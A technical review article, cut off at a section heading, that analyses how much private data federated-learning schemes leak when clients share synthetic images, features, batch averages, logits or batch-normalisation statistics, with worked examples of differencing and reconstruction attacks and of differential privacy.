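# What Federated Learning Schemes Reveal About Private Data When Clients Share Synthetic Data, Features, Logits or Batch Statistics

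## What clients send when they do not send raw data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the clients that hold them, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains on its own records and sends the result to a server, which combines the results from all clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for a system in which phones improve a shared model without uploading photographs or typed text. The phones send model weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

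In many later schemes, clients send artificial images, the numbers a network computes partway through processing a record, averages of records, summary statistics, or a model's output scores, either alongside the weights or instead of them. All of these depend on private records and can therefore reveal something about them. McMahan and colleagues noted that an update can never contain more information than the raw data behind it, which follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality. But a full copy of the data also satisfies that bound, so determining how much a message reveals requires examining the message itself.

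### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. One round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ splits its $n_k$ records into small batches. For each batch $b$ it moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the model's error, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is the error (the loss), $\nabla\ell$ its gradient and $\eta$ the step size. It may go through its data several times.
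3. The client sends its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$ to the server.
4. The server takes an average weighted by the number of records, $w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w_{t+1}^k$, with $n$ the total over the chosen clients.

In one test, McMahan and colleagues gave 100 clients 500 training images each from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Their network had about a million weights and reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds. In each round, the chosen clients uploaded all of the network's weights.

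Weights leak private data. If a model's inputs are word counts, for example, the non-zero entries of a gradient can show exactly which words a user typed. "Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data" describes attacks on denser networks as harder but "still possible". The schemes below are meant to leak less than this.

### Why clients send more than weights, or something else

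The most common reason to share synthetic data, features, logits or batch statistics is that clients' data differ. One phone may hold mostly pictures of dogs and another mostly receipts. Such data are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), or heterogeneous. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, McMahan and colleagues needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when they distributed the digits among clients at random, and 229 rounds with the same settings when most clients held only two of the ten digits. *FedImpro* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual explanation, "client drift", in which local models trained on dissimilar data end up far apart and their average is poor. *No Fear of Heterogeneity* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared networks layer by layer and found that the last layer, the classifier, differed most from client to client.

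Federated learning would be much more accurate if clients could see one another's data. *FedMix* (Yoon, Shin and colleagues, 2021) measured the difference on CIFAR-10 with two classes per client. Federated averaging reached 73.8% accuracy. Letting clients blend one another's raw images into training, which no real deployment would allow, raised accuracy to 88.2%. The paper's own scheme, in which clients share only averages of images, reached 81.2%. Much of the work on sharing data and statistics aims to close part of the gap between 73.8% and 88.2%.

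Sometimes the clients' models differ as well. Hospitals or software vendors, for example, may each have built their own network and may not want to disclose the design. Networks with different architectures have no matching sets of weights to average, so their owners need to exchange something else.

The third reason is bandwidth, since phones may upload at 1 megabyte per second or less. *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2018) compared federated averaging, where each device sent 1,199,648 weights per exchange, with a scheme where it sent 100 output scores. The second scheme was less accurate, but its messages were about twelve thousand times smaller. Computing power on the client can also matter, and needing less of it is the main selling point of split learning, described below.

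### Five kinds of message

*A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) groups schemes by whether clients share models, synthetic data or "knowledge". A finer division is more useful for studying privacy, because an average of images and a single image's features call for different attacks. The size of what a client sends can be compared with the size of the raw record, which for a 32 by 32 colour image is 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers.

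Synthetic images stand in for private ones. They often come from a generator, a network $G$ that turns random noise $z$ and a class label $y$ into an image, $\tilde{x} = G(z, y)$. In Jeong and colleagues' FAug (federated augmentation), each device identifies the labels for which it has few examples and uploads a handful of images with those labels, called seeds. The server adds more images to the collection, for instance through a web image search, and uses it to train a generative adversarial network, which pairs a generator with a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The devices then download the generator and use it to produce more images with the labels they are short of.

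In FAug, clients upload real private images as seeds, and the artificial images are generated only afterwards. The survey *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) describes the same order of steps as the general approach for this family. Jeong and colleagues left adding noise to the seeds for future work. In other schemes, the client generates artificial images and sends those. *A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models* (2024) includes several such schemes, some with differential privacy (defined below). Either way, each image consists of 3,072 numbers. A related scheme, FedGen, generates features instead of images. In *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Zhu, Hong and Zhou (2021) gave two reasons for this choice: generating inputs takes more computation, and it might leak "the user data profile", a phrase they did not define.

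Intermediate features, also called activations, are the numbers a network computes for one input at a layer before the last. Clients send them in split learning, which divides a network between the client, which holds the first layers $f_a$, and the server, which holds the rest, $f_b$. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) describes the procedure. For each record $x$, the client computes $z = f_a(x)$ and sends $z$ with the label. The server computes $f_b(z)$ and the error, then returns the gradient with respect to $z$, which the client uses to update its own layers. The result is the same as training on one machine. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes a U-shaped variant for hospitals in which the client also holds the final layers, so that it does not have to share diagnoses used as labels.

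The size of $z$ depends on where the network is cut. In the small CIFAR-10 network of Luo and colleagues, a cut after the first convolutional block would give 1,176 numbers per image, a cut after the second would give 400, and a cut just before the classifier would give 256. The client sends a new $z$ for each record on each pass through the data, so the traffic can be heavy. For a large network with 100 clients, Vepakomma and colleagues report 6 gigabytes per client for split learning and 3 for federated learning. With 500 clients, split learning sends less, at 1.2 gigabytes per client compared with 2.4.

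Averaged batch data are pixel-by-pixel means of several private records. In FedMix a client splits its data into batches of $M_k$ records and sends, for each batch,

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{M_k}\sum_{i=1}^{M_k} x_i, \qquad \bar{y} = \frac{1}{M_k}\sum_{i=1}^{M_k} y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the label written as a vector with a one in the place of the right class. The server passes the averages on to other clients, who use them to approximate training on blends of their own images with the senders' images. The approximation drops second-order terms, and what remains depends on the other clients' records only through their means. A batch costs 3,072 numbers for the image and ten for the label, whatever $M_k$ is. With $M_k = 1$ the client would be sending raw data. By default Yoon and colleagues averaged all of a client's records into one image. On CIFAR-10 the accuracy stayed between 79.5% and 81.4%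 for every setting from five records to all of them, so there was little to gain from small batches. A client with few records cannot form a large batch, however, and they suggested barring such clients from sending averages.

Feature statistics summarise the intermediate features of many records. In CCVR (classifier calibration with virtual representations), Luo and colleagues have each client $k$ compute, for every class $c$, the mean and covariance of the feature vectors $z_j$ of its $N$ records in that class:

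$$\mu_{c,k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_j, \qquad \Sigma_{c,k} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(z_j-\mu_{c,k})(z_j-\mu_{c,k})^{T}.$$

In CCVR, each client sends the mean $\mu_{c,k}$ and covariance of its feature vectors for each class. The server pools these across clients, draws artificial feature vectors from the resulting Gaussian distributions, and retrains the classifier on them. Other schemes call the mean alone a prototype. Tang and colleagues describe the CCVR message as "logits statistics", but the formulas use features from before the classifier. With 256 features, the mean for each class has 256 entries and the symmetric covariance has 32,896 distinct ones, which gives 33,152 numbers per class. For ten classes the total is 331,520, more than three times the roughly 93,000 weights of the network that produced the features.

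Batch-normalisation statistics are a smaller relative. Many networks contain layers that rescale each channel of activations by a stored mean and variance, calculated from the training data. Whoever receives the model receives these too. Fed-ZDAC, from Hao, El-Khamy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Fair Federated Learning with Zero-Shot Data Augmentation*, uses them to make images for classes that a client lacks. The client starts from random noise and adjusts an image $\bar{x}$ to minimise

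$$\sum_{\ell}\left(\lVert\bar\mu_\ell-\mu_\ell\rVert^2+\lVert\bar\sigma_\ell-\sigma_\ell\rVert^2\right)+\mathcal{H}(M(\bar x),\bar y).$$

The first part measures how far the artificial images' mean and spread at layer $\ell$ are from the stored values $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$. The second, $\mathcal{H}$, measures how far the model $M$ is from assigning the images the wanted label $\bar{y}$. The CIFAR-10 network in these experiments has two such layers of 16 channels each, so it stores 64 of these values. In a related scheme, Fed-ZDAS, the server runs the same procedure on each client's model. An attacker who wanted to see what a client's model had learned would start in much the same way.

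Logits, the raw scores a model gives to each class before their conversion into probabilities, are the last kind. FedMD, from Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, requires a public dataset that all parties hold. Each participant first trains its own network on the public data and then on its private data. In every round it computes scores $f_k(x_i^0)$ on public images $x_i^0$ and sends them to the server, which returns the average over the $m$ participants,

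$$\tilde f(x_i^0) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f_k(x_i^0).$$

Each participant trains its network towards that consensus and then trains again on its private data. The client sends no scores for its private images, which affect the message only through their effect on the model. With ten classes, a client sends ten numbers for each public image, or 50,000 for the 5,000 public images that Li and Wang used per round. The 100 scores in the bandwidth comparison above come from a different scheme, which needs no public data. In it, Jeong and colleagues had each device average its model's outputs, scaled to probabilities, over its private records of each label. These schemes are old by the standards of the field, but *Feature Distillation is the Better Choice for Model-Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) still includes both FedMD and a version of FedGen among its baselines.

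| Kind of message | Example scheme | Numbers sent, for 32 × 32 colour images | Do weights travel too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | FAug | 3,072 per image (real seeds, in FAug itself) | Depends on the training method that FAug accompanies |
| Intermediate features | Split learning | 256 to 1,176 per record and pass, in the network above | The client's layers go to the next client |
| Averaged batch data | FedMix | 3,072 per batch, and 10 for the label | Yes, every round |
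| Feature statistics | CCVR | 33,152 per class | Yes, throughout the training that precedes it |
| Batch-normalisation statistics | Fed-ZDAC | 64 per model | Yes, and the statistics are part of the model |
| Logits on public data | FedMD | 10 per public image | No |

These counts measure how much data clients send, but they are a poor guide to privacy. Sixty-four statistics computed over 500 images cannot contain much information about any one image, while 256 features of a single face may be enough to identify the person.

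### What the message adds to the weights

As the last column of the table shows, clients in FedMix, CCVR and FedGen send the extra message in addition to the usual model weights. An attacker who holds both can ignore one of them, so the pair reveals at least as much as either one alone. An experiment that attacks only the averages therefore gives a lower limit on what the whole scheme leaks.

CCVR clients send the server feature means and covariances that it cannot calculate from the weights it already has; if it could, the clients would have no reason to send them. Luo and colleagues wrote that CCVR raises "no additional privacy concern" because it transmits no representations of individual records, but that conclusion does not follow. The same claim would be easier to defend for Fed-ZDAC, whose clients make their artificial images from a global model they would have received anyway.

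In FedMD and split learning, clients send the server something other than model weights. The replacement could leak more or less than the weights would have. FedGen has a similar variant, in which clients share only the prediction layer and keep the feature extractor local.

### Who may attack, and what they may know

Shao and colleagues distinguish passive from active attacks. In a passive attack, semi-honest parties follow the protocol but try to infer what they can from the messages they receive. In an active attack, a malicious party departs from the protocol and alters messages so that clients release more information. Most published experiments concern passive attackers.

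The assumed attacker is usually a semi-honest server, because the server sees each client's message before any averaging. It often also has what it needs to interpret that message. In CCVR, for example, the server distributes the feature extractor that turns images into features, so it can test any candidate image against the statistics it received.

In split learning, the client updates its layers using gradients from the server, so a malicious server could send false gradients that push those layers towards features that are easier to invert. In any scheme where clients start from the server's weights, it could also tamper with those weights.

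What other clients see varies by scheme. In FedMix, a client receives averages of other clients' data, perhaps without being told whose data each average came from. In FAug, it receives the shared generator and can work out which labels others lacked from the labels the generator can produce. In FedMD, it sees only the consensus. Averaging protects little when the group is small. In the mean-score scheme of Jeong and colleagues, each device downloads the average over all the others, so with two devices, one of the settings they tested, each downloads exactly the other's message. In split learning, a client receives the current weights of $f_a$ from the client before it.

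In an early security argument, Gupta and Raskar conceded that a server could build a decoder for the features if it knew the weights of the client's layers. They argued that the server could not find those weights, because a fully connected layer with $N$ outputs has at least $N!$ equivalent arrangements. This only addresses a server that tries to guess the exact weights. It gives no protection if a client colludes with the server, and it does not settle whether an approximate decoder would be enough.

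Besides the model, attackers may have auxiliary data that resemble the private records, such as public chest X-rays for an attack on a hospital. They may also know labels or batch sizes, and they may compare messages from many rounds. A reconstruction that requires all of this is weaker evidence of danger than one that requires only the message.

### The possible harms, from coarse to fine

Leaks differ in how much detail they give. The following order runs from facts about a whole dataset to a copy of one record:

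1. Label counts: how many records of each class a client holds. FedGen's clients send these outright. Jeong and colleagues warn that the labels a device asks for can be sensitive in themselves, as when a patient's list of medical check-ups gives away the diagnosis.
2. Class averages: what a client's typical record of a class looks like, in pixels or in features.
3. Semantic information: what a particular record depicts, such as its class or the sex of the person in it, without its exact values.
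4. Membership: whether a given record was in the client's training data. The attacker already has the record and learns only that one fact about it.
5. Profile: the recognisable outline or overall look of a private record.
6. Near-exact copy: a reconstruction close to the original in every pixel or value.

The order reflects how much detail each leak reveals, which may not match how much harm it does. Revealing that someone's record is in an HIV clinic's dataset is worse than revealing a sharp picture of a truck.

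A privacy measure can also cover one harm and miss another. In FAug, clients may hide which labels they need by also uploading images from redundant labels. Jeong and colleagues define the leakage to the server as $t/(t+r)$, where $t$ is the number of labels needed and $r$ the number of redundant ones, so three of each gives one half. This formula measures only how exposed the needed labels are. Uploading real images from more redundant labels lowers the measured leakage, even though each image gives the server an exact copy of a record.

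### Differential privacy

An attack that fails proves only that this attack failed. Differential privacy is a guarantee against all attacks, including ones nobody has invented. In words, a randomised procedure is differentially private if replacing one record in its input changes the probability of any output only slightly, so that an observer of the output can tell little about that record. In symbols, a procedure $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

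$$P(\mathcal{M}(D) \in S) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(\mathcal{M}(D') \in S) + \delta.$$

The budget $\epsilon$ limits the ratio of the two probabilities. They differ by at most about 11% at $\epsilon = 0.1$, a factor of 2.7 at $\epsilon = 1$, and a factor of about 22,000 at $\epsilon = 10$, which is a very weak limit. When $\delta$ is zero, an attacker who starts from even odds guesses membership correctly with probability at most $e^\epsilon/(1+e^\epsilon)$, or 73% at $\epsilon = 1$.

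The term $\delta$ allows for failure, so it needs to be very small. A procedure that publishes the entire dataset with probability $\delta$ and otherwise publishes nothing satisfies the definition with $\epsilon = 0$. Hao and colleagues claim $(0, \delta)$-differential privacy for their method, so the strength of that guarantee depends on how small $\delta$ is.

Clients usually obtain the guarantee by adding random noise to the message. The amount depends on the sensitivity, the most that the message $f$ can change when one record is replaced:

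$$\Delta = \max_{D, D'} \lVert f(D) - f(D') \rVert.$$

Differential privacy requires little noise for a message with low sensitivity, meaning one that barely depends on any single record. A class average over thousands of records is an example. Group facts such as label counts and class averages can therefore remain visible even when the privacy guarantee prevents an observer from confidently telling whether a particular record was in the client's data.

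The unit of protection can also be larger than a record. Hao and colleagues apply the definition to sets of clients that differ in one client, so the output should hide whether any given client took part. For a phone with one owner, this guarantee is stronger and more natural than one for each record. But a hospital's participation is probably public, so its patients would want the guarantee for each record.

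## What averages and batch statistics determine by arithmetic

A server can learn some facts about private records by calculation alone, without training an attack or knowing what kind of data the clients hold. For each pixel, the mean of $M$ records gives one equation in $M$ unknown values, so a single average of several records usually doesn't determine the individual values. A second average that includes some of the same records can determine some of them, and so can a batch that holds only one record.

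### How FedMix clients make and use averages

By default, a FedMix client averages its whole dataset. Yoon and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 among 60 clients, so each average covers about 833 images. In FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, each client holds about 200 to 300 characters by one writer. Clients send their averages at the start, and again only if their data change.

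During training, a client picks one pair $(\bar{x}_j, \bar{y}_j)$ from the pooled averages for each batch of its own records. It then adjusts its weights to lower a loss that combines the pair with the batch.

The loss for one of the client's own images $x_i$ with label $y_i$ is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(f((1-\lambda)x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f((1-\lambda)x_i), \bar{y}_j\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}\cdot\bar{x}_j,$$

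where $f$ is the model and $\lambda$ a small mixing ratio, 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The term with $y_i$ is ordinary training on a slightly scaled-down image. The term with $\bar{y}_j$ pulls the prediction a little towards the other client's labels. The last term estimates how the loss would change if the client added a faint copy of the average image to its own. Every part that involves the other client's records is linear in them, which is why their means are enough.

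Yoon and colleagues place privacy risk outside the main scope of their paper but list several concerns. An average may contain traits that identify the client that sent it. If a client updates its average after every small change in its data, whoever receives the averages can work out what changed. Yoon and colleagues suggest updating averages only after enough data have changed at enough clients. They also suggest that the server average the entries of $m$ clients before passing them on. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.6% with $m = 4$ and 78.4% with $m = 10$, compared with 81.2% without this step. This extra averaging protects clients from one another, but the server still sees every original average.

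In *FedFA*, Zhou and Konukoglu (2023) object that exchanging averaged data has privacy issues and describe their own scheme as better at preserving privacy, but they support this with neither an attack nor a measurement. FedFA clients also send averages, though of features instead of pixels: a running mean and standard deviation for each channel at several layers. Averaged features are harder to read than averaged pixels, so the objection may well be right in practice, but establishing it would require comparing what each kind of average reveals.

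### Subtracting overlapping averages

Suppose that four records have the values 10, 200, 30 and 40 at one pixel. Their mean is 70. The client then replaces the record with value 40 by one with value 240, and the mean rises to 120. Four times the change of 50 is 200, which is exactly 240 − 40. In general, when a client replaces one of $M$ records,

$$M(\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}) = x_{\text{in}} - x_{\text{out}}.$$

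The server can repeat this at every pixel. The result looks like the new picture laid over a negative of the old one. If the server knows either picture, it can calculate the other.

When a client adds a record to $M$ existing ones, the count and the means before and after reveal the new record exactly, because $(M+1)\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - M\bar{x}_{\text{old}} = x_{\text{in}}$. Adding 240 to the original four values raises the mean from 70 to 104, and 5 × 104 − 4 × 70 = 240. *Differencing Attack*, a tutorial from the differential privacy software project OpenDP, applies the same formula to Californian incomes. It recovers one person's income, which was zero, from the mean over 1,000 people, the mean over everyone except that person, and the head count. When noise calibrated to sensitivity was added to the second mean, the formula returned 2,586,576 dollars instead.

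The server needs to know $M$ for this, and it usually does because federated averaging weights each client by its number of records. Otherwise, the server can compute $M$ from the mean labels when the old and new records belong to different classes, since two entries of $\bar{y}$ then change by exactly $1/M$.

Rounding can make the calculation inaccurate. If the client rounds each mean to a whole grey level, the error in the difference can reach $M$ levels, which is tolerable for five records but makes the result useless for 833. If the client instead rounds to 32-bit floating-point numbers, the usual format in machine learning, the error for 833 records is only about a hundredth of a grey level. The difference is a whole number, so the server can still recover it exactly.

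A client cannot prevent the subtraction by shuffling its records into new batches before each update, because the server can multiply each average by its batch size and add the results. The total covers the client's whole dataset however the client has split it, so two successive totals differ only by the changed record. If several records change at once, the server gets only the sum of their differences.

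In the published FedMix experiments, the clients' data never change, so the server cannot isolate new data by subtracting an old average from a new one. It might be able to if a client were a phone that takes new photographs every day.

Overlaps can also arise between clients. Secure aggregation protocols use cryptography to let the server learn the sum of the clients' messages without seeing any individual message. But Güler and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Secure Aggregation*, showed that this protection can fail over several rounds. In their example, clients 1 and 2 take part in one round, clients 2 and 3 in the next, and clients 1 and 3 in a third. If their messages stay at 10, 20 and 60, the server receives the sums 30, 80 and 70. It can then calculate client 1's message as (30 + 70 − 80)/2 = 10, and the other two in the same way.

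A proof by So and colleagues shows that a server that picks $K$ of $N$ clients at random in each round can almost certainly recover every client's message after $N$ rounds. The proof requires both $K$ and $N-K$ to be at least a fixed fraction of $N$, and it assumes that each client's message stays the same from round to round. They call this assumption a worst case for model weights, which change during training. It would hold exactly for averages of a fixed dataset if clients sent them again in every round. Their remedy is to restrict which groups of clients can take part together, so that the server can isolate only sums over at least $T$ clients.

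### How much a large batch protects

When $M = 1$, the average is the record itself. As $M$ grows, each record's influence on the average shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, so less noise is needed to hide it. But the average can still closely resemble a record that has little influence on it.

Four records with the values 100, 102, 98 and 100 have a mean of 100, which is within 2 of each. At any one pixel, the mean squared gap between an average and the records behind it is exactly the variance of the records, however many there are. Averaging a thousand photographs of unrelated scenes therefore gives a blur, but a thousand frames from a fixed security camera would average to a sharp picture of the room, in which anyone who stood still throughout would be recognisable.

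Averaging records of the same class is therefore risky, especially when they share a pose, as many medical scans do. Yoon and colleagues found that it did not improve accuracy either. When each batch held half a client's CIFAR-10 data, accuracy was 78.8% with data split by class and 81.2% with data split at random.

Yoon and colleagues also tested their proposal to bar clients with few records from sending averages. On FEMNIST with 300 clients, accuracy was highest when clients needed at least 100 records to send averages, so the protection did not reduce accuracy at that threshold.

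An average reveals some facts about its records at any batch size $M$. Multiplying the average label $\bar{y}$ by $M$ gives the exact number of records in each class. Since pixel values cannot be negative, no record can exceed $M\bar{x}$ at any pixel, and where the mean is zero every record is zero. For light handwriting on a black background, the zeros in the average are exactly the pixels that no character in the batch touches.

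### What the encoding in XorMixFL hides

XorMixFL, which Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2020) proposed in *XOR Mixup*, replaces the average with an operation borrowed from cryptography. XOR, written $\oplus$, compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. Applying it twice with the same number restores the original: $(A \oplus B)\oplus B = A$. The scheme has a single round of communication:

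1. The server announces a label for which it has too few examples, such as the digit 5.
2. A client picks an image $A$ of a 5 and an image $B$ with some other label, such as 2. It may first blend each with further images of the same label.
3. The client sends $A \oplus B$.
4. The server does not have $B$, so it uses an image $B'$ of a 2 from its own data and computes $A \oplus B \oplus B'$. The result is a noisy 5, which it adds to its training set.

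The quality of the decoded image depends on how well the bits of $B'$ match those of $B$. Suppose a pixel of $A$ is 200 and the same pixel of $B$ is 90. The client sends their bitwise XOR, 146. The server recovers 200 exactly if its pixel in $B'$ is 90, and gets 201 if that pixel is 91. But nearby values can have very different bits. If the pixel is 127 in $B$ and 128 in $B'$, all eight bits differ and the server gets 55 instead of 200.

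XOR hides a message perfectly when the other input is random, secret and never reused, but a picture of a digit is not random. Shin and colleagues tested their scheme on MNIST, where most pixels are black and have the value 0. Because $A \oplus 0 = A$, a client that XORs a 2 with a 5 sends the pixels of one image unchanged wherever the other is black. The operation scrambles values only where the strokes of the two digits overlap. Shin and colleagues ran their main accuracy tests without blending, in which case the message is essentially two raw digits drawn on top of each other. Photographs have few black pixels, so XOR would expose fewer of their pixels in this way.

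Reusing an image $B$ weakens the encoding further. If a client encodes $A_1$ and $A_2$ with the same $B$, the server can combine the two messages into $A_1 \oplus A_2$, which doesn't contain $B$. Clients pick $B$ at random, and the published algorithm doesn't prevent them from picking the same one twice. A client that encodes ten images, drawing each time from 200 candidates for $B$, has about a 20% chance of a repeat.

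Shin and colleagues report how much the decoded images differ from the raw ones as evidence of privacy, using a distance called multidimensional scaling. The mean scores ranged from 2,117 to 3,030 for XorMixFL and from 1,248 to 2,096 for plain blending. They offer no proof of privacy, and dissimilarity is weak evidence for it. A photographic negative differs greatly from the original at most pixels but still shows everything in it. The scores also describe images that the server decoded with its own $B'$, but the server can examine the encoded message directly.

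### Recovering a batch mean from running statistics

A batch-normalisation layer calculates the mean of each channel over the current batch and uses it to update a stored running mean. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*, from a widely used software library for neural networks, gives the rule as

$$r_{\text{new}} = (1-m)\,r_{\text{old}} + m\,b,$$

where $b$ is the batch mean and $m$ the momentum, 0.1 by default. Anyone who knows two successive running means can solve for the batch mean:

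$$b = r_{\text{old}} + \frac{r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}}{m}.$$

If the running mean moves from 2.0 to 2.3 with a momentum of 0.1, the batch mean was 2.0 + 0.3/0.1 = 5.0. The same calculation gives the batch variance. The server often knows the old value because it sent the client the model, including its running statistics. PyTorch also stores a count of the batches the layer has processed, so a client that returns all the stored values reveals how many batches it used.

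A server can recover the exact batch mean if a client processes one batch between messages. In *Federated BatchNorm*, described in *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning* (2024), each client updates its running mean and variance from one batch per round, and the clients' values together give the same running statistics as training on the pooled data. A server that receives each client's values separately can therefore calculate every batch mean.

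The result bears on a dispute about attacks that reconstruct images from gradients. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) notes that the code for one well-known attack gives the attacker the mean and variance of the private batch. It says this implicitly strengthens the attacker, since federated learning does not require clients to share those values. Clients need not share them, but a client that trains on one batch and returns its running statistics does so anyway. Clients can avoid this by withholding the statistics or by using a network without batch normalization layers. Yoon and colleagues removed these layers from their CIFAR networks, though they did so for accuracy.

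With several batches between messages, the server has one equation for several unknowns. After $k$ batches with means $b_1, \ldots, b_k$,

$$r_k = (1-m)^k r_0 + m\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-m)^{k-i}\,b_i.$$

The server can still calculate a weighted average of the batch means that gives later batches more weight. With 20 batches and a momentum of 0.1, the last batch has about 11% of the weight. The client also updates its model after every batch, so the $b_i$ come from slightly different versions of the model, and the server knows only the version it sent out.

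Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, saw the effect in experiments on chest X-rays. Their attack used the same update rule, also with 0.1, and matched gradients as well. Larger batches and more local training steps made the reconstructions worse, and they attribute the effect of extra steps to less accurate estimates of the batch statistics. Their clients held between 1 and 512 images and used batches of one, four or eight. In their tests with noise added to the updates, they counted an image as leaked if the reconstruction was closer to the original than the attacker's starting image was. Only the client with a single image leaked it.

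FedFA's running means follow a similar rule, with a known starting value of zero and a coefficient $\alpha$ for the old value. Zhou and Konukoglu report good accuracy at $\alpha = 0$, where the client sends the mean for its last batch and the server doesn't have to solve for it. In one of their tests on prostate scans, some clients had 32 training samples and used batches of 16, so each message combined only two new batch means.

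### What a channel's mean contains

How much an exact batch mean reveals depends on what is being averaged. PyTorch averages each channel over all records in the batch and all positions in the image. At the first convolution layer, this averaging removes almost everything except colour.

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At position $p$ its output is

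$$o(p) = \beta + \sum_{c}\sum_{u} w_{c,u}\,x_c(p+u),$$

where $c$ runs over the three colours, $u$ over the places in the filter, and $\beta$ is a constant. Apart from the borders, every pixel meets every filter weight exactly once as the filter slides, so the average over all positions is

$$\bar{o} = \beta + \sum_c \Big(\sum_u w_{c,u}\Big)\bar{x}_c.$$

The means depend on the image only through $\bar{x}_c$, its average red, green and blue values. A layer with 64 channels has 64 means, but all follow from these three numbers. Scrambling the pixels of a photograph would leave the three averages unchanged, so outlines cannot be recovered from them. This holds when the normalisation comes directly after the convolution, as it usually does.

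Networks commonly pad the borders of an image with zeros. With a 3 by 3 filter and a border of zeros one pixel wide, the mean also depends on the totals of the outermost rows and columns and on the four corner pixels. It therefore depends on nine numbers per colour instead of one, which is still far too few to recover an outline.

The variance of a filter's output depends on how the pixels are arranged. Suppose two rows of pixels, 0, 0, 100, 100 and 0, 100, 0, 100, each wrap around so that the last pixel is followed by the first. A filter that subtracts each pixel from the next gives 0, 100, 0, −100 for the first row and 100, −100, 100, −100 for the second. Both outputs have a mean of zero, but their variances are 5,000 and 10,000. Variances at the first layer therefore measure texture, such as how busy an image is and which direction its edges run. They do not show where anything is, because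 shifting a row sideways leaves the variance the same.

In deeper layers, the means also depend on how the pixels are arranged, because networks typically set negative outputs to zero before the next convolution. If we ignore the rescaling in between, the two rows then have means of 25 and 50, although their average brightness is identical. A mean in a deeper layer roughly measures how strongly a certain pattern occurs in the batch.

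Averaging over positions can still preserve information about position. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed a CIFAR-10 image in one cell of an otherwise black grid. They trained a network to identify the cell after averaging each channel over the whole grid, and it was right every time on grids of up to 7 by 7. When they shuffled the order of the channels in a similar network, accuracy on the largest grid fell to between 21% and 24%. The networks had learned to use particular channels for particular places. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) identifies padding with zeros as the key source of position information, but Islam and colleagues also got perfect accuracy with two other kinds of padding. Their main test shows that channel means can hold position when a network has learned to encode it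 there. The test used averages over one image, whereas batch-normalisation statistics mix the positions of all the objects in a batch.

The number of stored values puts a rough limit on what they can determine. The 64 values in the small network mentioned earlier cannot determine the 3,072 numbers in even one CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-18, a common larger network, has 4,800 normalised channels and therefore 9,600 means and variances. For a batch of one such image, this gives the server more equations than unknowns. The image could then be the only solution, though the count does not prove that it is. A batch of 32 images has 98,304 unknowns, and the statistics leave most of them undetermined.

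### When the attacker can guess the other values

These calculations show what any recipient can determine from a message alone, but they set no upper limit on what an attacker with prior knowledge can infer. A mean of 70 over four pixels is compatible with 10, 200, 30 and 40 and with millions of other combinations, but an attacker who knows or can guess three of the values can calculate the fourth. Most combinations would look like static as pictures, so an attacker who expects faces or X-rays can discard them. Optimisation methods that generate images from batch-normalisation statistics rely on this kind of knowledge.

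*Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020) describes an attack on InstaHide, a scheme that hides a private image by mixing it with others and scrambling the colours. In the test, each of 100 private CIFAR-10 images was mixed with three images from a public set of 9,900. Each pixel gives one equation in four unknowns, so arithmetic alone cannot recover the private image. The attack instead compares the mixture with every public image and picks out the most similar ones. It found all three public images in 69% of cases. Once the attacker has restored the colours accurately, subtracting these three images leaves a near-perfect copy of the private one.

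## Attack experiments on shared intermediate features

Unlike a FedMix average, which mixes many records, each message in split learning describes one record, transformed only by the client's part of the network. Some layers lose information. A max-pooling layer, for example, keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7, 7, 7, 7 both become 7. Other layers add redundancy, such as a convolution with many filters, which represents the same image patch in many ways. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, point out that intermediate features are often larger than the input.

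Clients also send features of single records in FedGKT (group knowledge transfer), which He, Annavaram and Avestimehr proposed in 2020. Each client trains a small network and sends the server the features, logits and label of every record. The server trains a larger network on them and returns its own logits. A curious FedGKT server therefore holds much the same material as a split-learning server, though it returns no gradients for the features. The next section covers attacks on averages, including Tang and colleagues' comparison of single features with mean features in FedImpro.

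Most of the recent attacks target split inference, where a client runs the first layers of a trained model and sends the features to a server for a prediction. The client's layers stay fixed during inference, but in training they change after every batch. The experiments therefore show what a given layer's features contain, but a server may be able to extract less during a real training run.

### Matching features and training an inverse network

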